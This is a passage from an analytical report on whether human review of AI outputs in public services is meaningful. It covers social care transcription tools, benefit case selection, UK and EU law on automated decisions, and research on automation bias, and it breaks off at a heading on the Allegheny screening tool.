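# Meaningful Human Review of AI in Public Services: The Role of Frontline Staff, Affected People and Deliberation

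## How public services use AI and who is asked to check it

Public services in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that officials used to do unaided, such as estimating which families will need support, choosing which benefit claims to investigate, or writing up a conversation about an older person's care. The AI output may be a risk score, a selection of cases, a transcript, a summary or a draft. Public bodies usually promise that a person will check the output before it affects anyone, and the law requires this check for some decisions. In social work, the social worker who held the conversation normally checks the output.

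Much of the recent evidence comes from England, where local councils provide social care. This means helping disabled and older adults with daily life, and supporting and protecting children at risk.

### Three kinds of tool

Some tools score or rank people. A statistical model uses data about a person, such as age and past contact with services, to produce a number or a category, for example a high risk of needing residential care within a year. Staff use the result to decide whom to see first or which service to offer. The Local Government Association's survey of English councils, *State of the sector* (2025), classes such systems as "predictive AI" and gives the example of assigning an adult to a social care treatment pathway. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes automated decisions with widely varying stakes, from parking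 violations to welfare and parole.

Agencies use similar arithmetic to select cases for investigation. A benefits agency cannot investigate every claim, so a model picks the claims most likely to contain fraud or error, and investigators open those files. An investigator may well find that nothing is wrong with a flagged file. But she does not open the files the model passed over, so she cannot tell from her own caseload which of them it should have flagged, or whether it flags one group of claimants more often than another.

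Tools that write are the newest of the three. Most use large language models, which generate text from patterns in a vast body of existing text. *Transcribing trust*, a project description from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, explains how these tools commonly work in social care. Software turns an audio recording into a transcript, and some products also generate a summary, a recommendation or a document that fits the council's existing forms. Public bodies also use language models to summarise consultation responses, where hundreds of residents may have commented on a draft plan, but an official who reads only the summary cannot tell whose objections were left out.

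These tools increasingly overlap. Parker (2025), an associate director of the same institute, points out in *Transcribing trust* that "transcription" is becoming a misnomer because many of the products now also offer report writing and decision support.

### Frontline staff, affected people and the human in the loop

Frontline staff are employees who deal directly with the public, such as social workers, benefits caseworkers and the screeners who answer calls about children at risk. Affected people are those an AI output describes or whose treatment it influences, and their families and carers. Murray-Rust and colleagues use the narrower term "decision subjects" for people on the receiving end of AI decisions. The wider term matters in social care, where giving a man fewer hours of help may lead his daughter to give up her job.

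"Human in the loop" means that a person sees an AI system's output before it takes effect and can change it. The term applies whether the reviewer has two minutes or two hours, and whether or not they have met the person the output describes.

How she uses that position is largely up to her. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of this discretion in public services in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than time, and rules that never quite fit the case in front of them, so they decide for themselves whom to see first, which rules to enforce and what to overlook. Lipsky argued that these choices together are the policy the public experiences, whatever the legislature or head office wrote.

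Frontline staff also use discretion in how they work with AI. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's research on transcription tools across 17 local authorities. Some social workers chose not to record certain families. Others dictated notes to the tool while travelling between appointments, or left it running in internal meetings. Some wanted only the transcript, while others also used the summary. They spent anywhere from a few minutes to hours checking the output. Even when a council has one written rule on checking, each social worker's practice can amount to a separate policy in Lipsky's sense.

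According to Parker, social workers also assume full responsibility for what the tools produce. But when the government issued its first AI guidance for social care in England in November 2026, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting the use of AI. The guidance is non-statutory, according to News Anyway's *Government publishes first AI guidance for children's and adult social care* (2026), so councils have no legal duty under it to take on this responsibility.

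### One summary, from the visit to the decision

Suppose a social worker visits an 84-year-old woman who lives alone and had a fall in the spring. The council has to assess what care she needs. With the woman's agreement, the social worker records the visit on her phone. The woman says she gets to the shops every week. When asked how, she says her daughter drives her and carries the bags. Her hands shake as she pours the tea. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is building a tool for this kind of visit. Its *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) lists recording on a phone in the home, even without a signal, among the features that officers need.

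At this point two people know everything that matters, but the audio recording misses details such as shaking hands. Parker's 2025 article raises the open question of whether notes made with these tools will come to include only what people say aloud, and lose body language, silence and movement.

Software then turns the sound into text. An unfamiliar accent, a television in the background or two people talking at once can cause errors, and language models sometimes make up content, which engineers call hallucination. Nobody is reading the text at this stage, though the developer may be running automated tests, and MHCLG plans continuous tests of accuracy, summary quality and bias. Such tests can show that a tool does badly with a regional accent, but they are much less likely to show that this woman said "can't" where the transcript has "can".

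The tool then condenses an hour of talk into half a page. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, a study of carers' attitudes by Meers, Leishman and colleagues, describes the usual format as a standardised template. Under "daily living", the draft correctly says that the woman goes to the shops weekly, but it does not mention the daughter. The social worker was in the room and can add this if she reads the draft while she still remembers the visit.

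A social worker checking a summary cannot detect some kinds of fault. Parker recounts a study by Sam Rickman, who used language models to produce 30,000 summaries of real case notes from more than 600 people, changing only the gender of the person described. Meta's Llama 3 gave similar summaries for men and women, but Google's Gemma did not. In one pair, Mr Jones was "unable to access the community", while Mrs Jones, with identical notes, was "able to manage her daily activities" despite problems with mobility and memory. A social worker who saw only Mrs Jones's summary could find every word of it defensible. She would need to compare the two versions to see the fault, but ordinary casework produces only one.

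The social worker now corrects the draft. Under MHCLG's design, an officer must review any AI-generated text before it enters a case record, and social workers using other tools have caught serious errors at this stage. The woman knows better than anyone how much depends on her daughter, but in the workflow MHCLG describes, it is the officer who reviews and edits the draft.

Once the social worker approves the summary, it becomes part of the council's record of the woman. A colleague who takes over the case will read it, and a manager who has never met her may read it too. If the council has deleted the recording by then, neither can check the summary against it.

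Three months later that manager decides how many hours of home care the council will pay for. He reads that the woman goes to the shops every week and concludes that she needs no help with shopping. He could notice if two documents in the file contradicted each other, but he could hardly notice a missing sentence, because the file looks complete without it. The woman may be the first to see that something is wrong, when the letter arrives and the hours are too few. She would have to obtain the record to find the sentence that led to the decision.

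A social worker who types up her own notes late at night also leaves things out. Parker accepts that responsible use of AI tools may produce records as good as, or better than, those of an overworked professional, which is a fair argument against demanding perfection from the tools. The effect on the social worker's own memory of the case is less clear. She has to reconstruct the visit to write a note from scratch, but may not have to when she approves a fluent draft. Parker lists the effect on professionals' understanding and retention among the questions that evaluations still have to answer.

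### How widely services use these tools

Generative AI, which produces text or images, is much more common than predictive AI in the available counts. In a Local Government Association survey that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, 95 per cent of the councils that replied were using or exploring AI, with 83 per cent using or exploring generative AI and 20 per cent predictive AI. Only a third of councils replied, and those with AI work to report may have been more likely to do so. Half of the respondents said they were at the very beginning of their work with AI. The predictive AI category does not separate tools that score people from tools that select cases, and reliable counts of either are hard to find.

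Fenning (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, reviewed 101 published case studies and likewise found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses, though councils choose which uses to publicise.

The figure quoted for social workers' use of AI, "around a third", comes from *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*, a June 2025 report in the trade publication Community Care. Of the 861 practitioners who answered, 30 per cent said they used AI tools in their daily work, compared with 21 per cent of 713 in a similar earlier poll. The question covered AI tools of any kind, so the share who used transcription was probably smaller.

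Figures for particular products are firmer. According to Parker, 85 local authorities were using one transcription tool in 2025. Twenty-two councils piloted the government's own tool, Minute, and MHCLG wants about 1,000 people in at least 12 councils to be using its successor, Local Transcribe, by the end of the 2026–27 financial year. MHCLG is starting with housing officers and lists adult and children's social care among the services that could follow. The probation service has moved faster. It gave all its officers a tool called Justice Transcribe in February and March 2026, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*.

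Other countries are also expanding their use of AI. In Singapore, the social service organisation PPIS began using an AI note-taking tool at one family centre in April 2025 and extended it to all its sites two months later, according to Berita Harian's *Pekerja sosial PPIS jimat masa guna AI catat nota sesi kaunseling*. United States federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI of every kind in an April 2026 inventory, and ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports that the total had more than doubled in a year.

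Rules have not kept up with this growth. In sessions MHCLG held with 60 English councils in April 2026, the councils reported that there were no clear, common minimum expectations on AI ethics, and that they lacked the skills and training to buy, use and govern the tools (MHCLG, *From engagement to delivery*, 2026).

### What public bodies expect to gain

The first reason public services use AI is to save staff time. Parker estimates that social workers spend only about 20 per cent of their working week face to face with people, and many social workers in the institute's research were enthusiastic about anything that reduced paperwork. The Ministry of Justice and the prison and probation service estimate that Justice Transcribe will save officers around 450,000 hours a year. Ministers hope that social workers will spend the time they save with the people they support.

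The government cites figures from a pilot in Swindon's adult social care service to support the hope that AI will give staff more time with people. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that an AI tool cut administrative time by 63 per cent in the pilot. The time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation itself fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The combined time fell from 5.5 hours to 2, or about 64 per cent, which is close enough to the headline figure to suggest that the department may have counted the conversation as administration. In any case, the conversation became an hour shorter, so the figures are weak evidence that AI gives staff more time with people.

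The other expected gain is lower costs, which MHCLG's *Introducing Local AI* (2026) lists among the aims of its programme for councils. Councils have reason to want savings because, as Fenning notes, their core funding per person fell by 18 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2024. He found few robust measurements of what AI had achieved and no evidence, by early 2026, that it had reduced the number of council jobs. He did judge the efficiency gains from transcription to be significant, because the outputs are typically good enough and officers can easily review them. Parker is more doubtful that review is easy, since it remains unclear how much checking the outputs need.

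By November 2026 at least one council was linking AI to a smaller workforce. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that a tool could help to replace the posts the county is cutting. Most of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's research said they could still decide how to use the time they saved. One team leader expected that this might change, through larger caseloads or targets for quicker appointments. Either change would leave staff less time to check drafts.

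## What separates a meaningful review from a nominal one

When a manager raises caseloads, the social worker still opens and approves each draft, and the council can still truthfully tell residents that a person checks every record. But her review may now be nominal, meaning that it formally takes place but has little chance of finding an error or changing the result. In a meaningful review, the people who check have the information, skill, time and authority to find errors and get them corrected.

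### The conditions of a meaningful review

For a review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs access to the evidence, competence, enough time, authority to change the result, and freedom from penalty for changing it. A review can fail if even one of these is missing.

The manager who set the 84-year-old woman's home care hours had only the file, so however skilled he was, he could not have known about her daughter. Evidence here means something other than the output, such as the recording, the original notes or a conversation with the person. A reviewer who sees only a risk score can judge little more than whether the number looks odd.

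A competent reviewer understands both the work and the tool. Suppose a screener who has answered calls about children for twenty years sees a family with a score of 18 out of 20. If she reads this as a 90 per cent chance of harm, she will misjudge the risk despite her experience. The score may only rank the family against other families, and most children in families with an 18 may never come to harm. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) complain that laws call for effective human oversight without treating it as a capacity that people have to develop. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on reviewers, but the complaint fits this example because nobody taught the screener what the score meant.

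Time is the easiest condition to measure. A caseworker with 60 flagged claims in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, she can read about a third of them or skim them all. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that when staff have little time and many targets, it is rational for them to accept the machine's output, because questioning it has more drawbacks for them than apparent benefits. He calls the result "procedural theater".

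A reviewer may also find an error but be unable to correct it. For example, a benefits caseworker may notice that the system has credited someone else's wages to a claimant, but the software may only let her add a comment before it stops the payment overnight.

Finally, reviewers need to know that they will not be penalised for disagreeing with the tool. If a screener lowers a family's score and the child later comes to harm, she will have to defend her judgement to an inquiry, whereas a colleague who accepted a score that was too low can say that he followed the tool. Staff can learn from this that deferring is safer, even if nobody threatens them. The penalty can also be as small as a remark in an appraisal about cases that took too long.

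Outsiders cannot easily tell whether these conditions hold. The most obvious measure, the override rate (the share of outputs that staff change or reject), is ambiguous, because a rate close to zero could mean either that the tool is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its outputs. Reviewers who have everything they need can still make mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Experiments on reviewers have measured this bias.

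### Output review, system review and design review

Output review means checking one result, as the social worker does when she reads a draft summary. System review means checking the pattern across many results. Design review means asking whether the tool should exist and in what form.

Rickman's comparison of summaries for men and women was a system review. Such a comparison can reveal a bias that no single summary shows, but it cannot reveal that a particular woman has stopped cooking since her social worker wrote the notes. In a design review, reviewers might first have asked whether the council needed summaries at all or could have managed with transcripts.

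The five conditions apply to all of this work, but what they require depends on the kind of review. In a system review, the evidence is a large set of outputs and what happened afterwards to the people affected. Reviewers also need the power to suspend or alter the tool, which few caseworkers have. Changes are easiest to make during a design review, but evidence is most limited then because nobody has yet used the tool on real cases.

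The levels also depend on each other. If fifty social workers correct the same misleading phrase and none reports it, their records will be right, but the council won't learn that the tool keeps producing it.

### What European data protection law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects (quoted in *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, from the UK regulator, the ICO). It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that legislation authorises.

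None of the five conditions appears in Article 22, so almost everything depends on how the word "solely" is interpreted. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, fills part of the gap. When someone exercises their right to human intervention, the guidance, as quoted by the ICO, calls for a reviewer with "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything that person has added.

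In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed one loophole in the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts, and a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender took the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A public body that buys risk scores therefore cannot avoid the article by having an official take the final decision if she does little more than act on the scores. The court did not settle how much reliance counts as strong, or what a reviewer must do to show independence. The judgment came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

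### What UK law requires

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful". Decision-makers must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers may also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying which cases count as meaningful involvement. They could use that power to raise the standard or to accept a cursory check as meaningful.

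The new law also changed the rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Public bodies may now let a machine make most significant decisions, provided they tell the person affected about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the MPs examining the bill that it took away people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them.

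*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from LOTI, London's local government innovation body, explains that human review has two functions in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and public bodies must also provide it to comply with data protection law. A council that calls its review meaningful is therefore also claiming that it does not owe the person the four safeguards. If the review is in fact nominal, she is still entitled to them, but she would have to find out how the official worked and prove that the review was nominal.

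The Act has similar provisions for the police. They may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but only if they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A process with any human in the loop would pass that test, even if that person never looked at the decision.

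The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has gone furthest in spelling out what "meaningful" involves. Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026 is more demanding than the Act. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
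- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because decisions about some people would go unchecked. Someone who only designed the system does not count as involved in the decision. Organisations should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

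The list does not cover how much time reviewers should have or how they are protected if they disagree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), however, describes the ICO's earlier view that reviewers need authority to override an output and confidence that nobody will penalise them for it. In the same post, the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

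One example in the new draft also sets a low standard. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. But the manager looks only at the clocking-in data, which would not show that the clock was wrong or that the employee had agreed a later start with her supervisor.

The guidance may still change. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). The ICO has reason to want more clarity, since its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

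### The EU AI Act and the US memorandum

The EU's AI Act regulates tools rather than decisions. Its list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits and services. Under Article 14, the developer must build such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". "Support" could include time, but neither article mentions freedom from penalty.

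Article 27 comes closest to a design review. Before first use, a public body must assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights and name the groups it is likely to affect, the harms they may suffer and the arrangements for oversight. Officials can do all of this without speaking to anyone in those groups. A recital suggests involving their representatives, but recitals are not binding. Article 26 requires employers to inform workers before introducing a high-risk system, and organisations to tell people when they use one in decisions about them, but neither duty includes asking for their views.

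Public bodies do not have to comply with these duties yet. EU amendments have postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets requirements for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI, broadly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal.

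The memorandum also requires agencies to consult end users and the public and to use their feedback. End users would normally include the frontline staff who work with a tool, so the memorandum brings staff and the public into the same process, which is unusual. But it prescribes no method and does not specifically mention the people a tool describes, whereas its 2024 predecessor referred to "affected communities". An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the requirements in writing. The memorandum binds only federal agencies, while states and counties run child protection. Some states are writing their own rules. Spatola cites a briefing on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, whose frameworks include impact assessments and requirements for human review.

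European and UK law have a weaker duty to consult. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation assessing the risks of using personal data must seek the views of the people concerned, or their representatives, "where appropriate". The organisation is the first to decide when consultation is appropriate.

| Text | Evidence | Competence | Time | Authority | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
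| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No | No | No |
| *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, section 80 | No | No | No | No | No |
| ICO draft guidance | Yes | Yes | Only that review comes before the decision takes effect | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Partly: reviewers must be able to interpret the output | Yes | No, unless "support" includes it | Yes | No |
| M-25-21 | No | Yes | Only for reviews on appeal, which must be timely | Partly: a general duty of oversight and intervention | No |

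A service could comply with every text in the table while giving its reviewers seven minutes per case and reprimanding those who fall behind.

### When an official decides every claim but a model chooses the claimants

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. In a Targeted Case Review, its staff check whether a claimant is getting the right amount. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that they may find that a payment is too high, too low or fraudulent. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was trialling a machine learning model to help choose which claims to review. A spokesperson said that decisions on the selected cases "will always be made by a DWP member of staff".

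For the decision about payment, this could well be a meaningful review, because the official has evidence that did not come from the model. The official can ask for bank statements, question the claimant and conclude that nothing is wrong. There is some doubt about competence, though, since the Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review* records a plan to outsource over 40 per cent of the reviewing staff and leave their training to the contractor.

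But a person or a system has already chosen who must go through a review, and the spokesperson's assurance does not cover that choice. The choice matters because most people selected have done nothing wrong. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20 per cent of reviewed claims proved incorrect in 2024–25, a lower share than the department expected. IBTimes UK cites 21 per cent from the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School. At the 21 per cent rate, a million reviews would put 790,000 people with correct claims through the process. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect the scheme to reach millions of claimants in the coming years.

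Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Case Reviews*, warned early on that the process would burden claimants, many of them vulnerable. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol whose claim the department reviewed repeatedly from August 2024, although her GP had warned that she was a suicide risk. The report does not link her selection to a model. One review ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, but her account is mainly about the distress of being reviewed repeatedly, which a correct final decision would not have undone.

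Officials can also decide every case correctly without noticing that the selection was unfair. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants and 500 incorrect claims. A model picks 1,000 people from one group and 200 from the other, and a fifth of those picked in each group have incorrect claims. The two groups look equally suspect to the officials, who decide every case correctly. But 800 people in the first group have had to prove that their correct claims were correct, compared with 160 in the second.

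Only a system review would find this, and an earlier DWP model shows the risk is real. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 of a model that vets Universal Credit payments for fraud. The assessment found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department does carry out system reviews, then, but the public learned of this one through a freedom of information request. For the new model, the department says some selection criteria must stay confidential because publishing them could help people evade detection. That concern is reasonable, but it does not rule out showing the criteria to an independent panel.

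The model's critics tend to underrate the case for it. The department has to choose which claims to review somehow, and choosing more accurately would spare people with correct claims an unnecessary review. If 40 per cent of the selected claims were incorrect instead of 21, the department could find the same 210,000 incorrect claims with 525,000 reviews instead of a million, and the number of people reviewed despite having correct claims would fall from 790,000 to 315,000. The department could publish results for each group showing whether the trial achieves anything like this.

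In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The reply, in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. It stated that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, since a Targeted Case Review is a check on accuracy, but it does not rule out indirect referral, because staff could refer a suspicious case onwards.

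It is uncertain whether the UK's rules on automated decisions cover the choice of claimants to review. The ICO defines "decision" broadly enough to include this choice, but it is harder to say whether opening a review has a "similarly significant" effect on someone whose payments continue. The SCHUFA judgment does not resolve this, because the official who sets the payment relies on bank statements and need not use the score.

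### When only rejections need a justification

Suppose a council's social workers can accept a risk score with one click but must write a justification to reject one. A social worker with 30 cases in a seven-hour day has 14 minutes for each, and if a justification takes ten, she has four left for the case. She has the discretion and authority listed in the ICO's criteria, but she doesn't have time to justify every disagreement, so she will probably object only to the worst errors.

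The council has a good reason for requiring staff to explain why they reject a score. Staff may show selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe, including stereotypes. Someone who rejects a low score because she distrusts a family on sight should have to explain herself. But selective adherence can also lead her to accept a high score because it confirms her suspicion, and the rule doesn't require her to explain that. The council could require a sentence of explanation either way, or ask for reasons on every rejection and on a random sample of acceptances. Without some change like this, the review is likely to become nominal for anyone with a full caseload.

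### When the tool works and its purpose is wrong

A council could train a model to predict which disabled adults would accept fewer hours of care without complaint, and reassess those adults first. The reviewer has complete files, enough time and a manager who welcomes disagreement, and she finds that the predictions are accurate. Her output review meets all five conditions but protects nobody, because the fault lies in what the council trained the model to predict.

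A system review would not help much either, since it might well show that the model is equally accurate for every group. The reviewer needs a way to take her objection to people who can withdraw the tool. The ICO is right that designing a system is not the same as taking part in an individual decision. But if a council treated the ICO's criteria as a complete account of human review, nothing would prompt it to ask whether the tool should exist.

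### The argument for involving both staff and affected people

The case for a more demanding kind of review, in which frontline staff and affected people both take part, rests on five claims:

1. A check protects people only if those who carry it out can see errors and get them changed.
2. Some errors are visible only to staff, some only to the people described, and some only across many cases.
3. Seeing these errors takes time, training and pay.
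4. People who each see part of the problem must bring their views together by exchanging reasons.
5. Their conclusions must be able to alter the decision.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, which could be an objection to the first claim. If a tool is more accurate than the staff who check it, people might be safer with an automated decision and a good right of appeal. UK law now takes roughly this approach to most decisions. But an appeal, like a staff review, fails if nobody can see the error. The woman with too few hours of care, for example, can hardly appeal against a sentence missing from a record she has never read.

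The word "only" in the second claim is easy to attack. Analysts with good data may find faults that neither staff nor families noticed, and may find more as records improve. They would still miss some errors, because no analysis of records can recover a fact that nobody wrote down, but it would take evidence to show how many.

Careful review costs money, and many people doubt that it is worth it. An hour spent checking drafts leaves staff with an hour less for people on the waiting list, so it may do more good to let small errors through and correct them on request. This seems right to me for a parking fine, where the stakes are small. It is less convincing for a care assessment, where the person may not notice the error and may have gone months without help by the time anyone corrects it.

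A meeting lets people work out how their different accounts fit together. A form could collect the social worker's correction, the daughter's comment and the analyst's table, but somebody would still have to reconcile them. The record shows the woman going to the shops every week, for example, and her daughter says that she cannot go alone. Both are true, and there is no sensible midpoint. When people are estimating the same thing, the average of their separate estimates is often more accurate than a group's verdict, and in a meeting the most senior person tends to talk while the rest agree.

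The last claim faces a democratic objection. Councillors answer to voters for the budget and a panel of staff and carers does not, so if the panel's conclusions were binding, unelected people would be deciding how to spend public money. This is a good reason not to give such a panel the final word on everything, but it does not justify letting the council ignore the panel. The panel could have intermediate powers, such as a right to a reasoned reply or to delay a tool until the reply arrives. Some laws go further and require public review before certain tools can be adopted.

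## What frontline staff catch and what they miss

Most rules on human review assume that a person reviewing an AI output can tell when it is wrong. Green (2022) reviewed the research on how people use such outputs in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people usually cannot tell. Studies of screeners who take calls about children at risk are more encouraging, though the screeners corrected some kinds of error much better than others.

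### The case against relying on the individual reviewer

Green collected 41 documents from around the world on the role of humans when governments use algorithms. They included laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that staff keep their discretion. Only seven require the human contribution to be "meaningful", and none defines the word precisely.

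Green uses "human oversight" to mean only output review. His first criticism is that people are bad at it, because they follow wrong advice and reject good advice. Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, staff fail to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a screener takes a worrying call less seriously because the family's score is low. In a commission error, staff act on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a caseworker might stop a payment because the system flagged it, even though a payslip in the same file shows the flag is wrong.

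According to the research Green cites, training does not eliminate this bias, and explaining an algorithm's result can make people trust wrong results more. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Part of the difficulty lies in the job itself. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in a 1983 paper on industrial automation that an organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check the machine's work. The argument is strong for predictions, because nobody who answers a hotline can know whether a child will be in foster care in two years. It is weaker for transcripts and summaries, because a social worker who spent an hour in someone's kitchen is a better source than the software on what they talked about.

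Green's second criticism is that promising human review is itself harmful. It reassures the public about tools that agencies should perhaps not use at all. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers get, but answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. The promise also shifts blame onto staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed sloppy investigative work, and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The English social workers who take full responsibility for what a transcription tool writes are in a similar position to the detective, since they did not choose the tool either.

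Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify its proposed use of an algorithm in writing. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and whether tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, while the agency can rely mainly on the algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable. In the mixed cases people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, show that it improves their decisions. Finally, the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report before staff could use the algorithm.

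This would shift much of the scrutiny from outputs to design. But tests before launch cannot catch faults that appear afterwards, so someone still has to review the outputs.

### Experiments with professionals

Some of the experiments Green cites tested members of the public, but wrong AI advice can also mislead professionals. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for the EU's own institutions, describes several experiments on professionals in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short written cases. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple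 explanation.

In the largest experiment in the document, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some saw recommendations from an AI system and others did not. The researchers used two systems, only one of which they had designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS's summary, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

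The first result may have little to do with attitudes, since someone who decides one application at a time may be unable to tell which system she is using. The second is more troubling for public services because it suggests that reviewers can recognise unfairness and still do what they think their employer wants. Something like this happened in Australia between 2016 and 2019, when the Robodebt scheme compared tax records with benefit claimants' reports and issued debt notices where they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without a proper review.

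The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers mistaken:

- Two concern the technology. They are that a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person when it meets others.
- Seven concern people and systems working together. They are that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, that reviewers have the authority to decide, that they have workable means of overriding the system, that a human and a machine do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a poor system.
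- Three concern the reviewers, who supposedly know what to do, are able to do it, and have intentions that suit the role.

Advisers in Poland's job centres had problems with all five conditions of a meaningful review. From 2014 to 2019 an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The way the system presented its results also made them hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

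The EDPS chose its cases to illustrate the twelve assumptions, so they cannot show how often oversight fails. They also do not show what happens when reviewers have good evidence and real authority. The most useful studies of this come from American child protection.

### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

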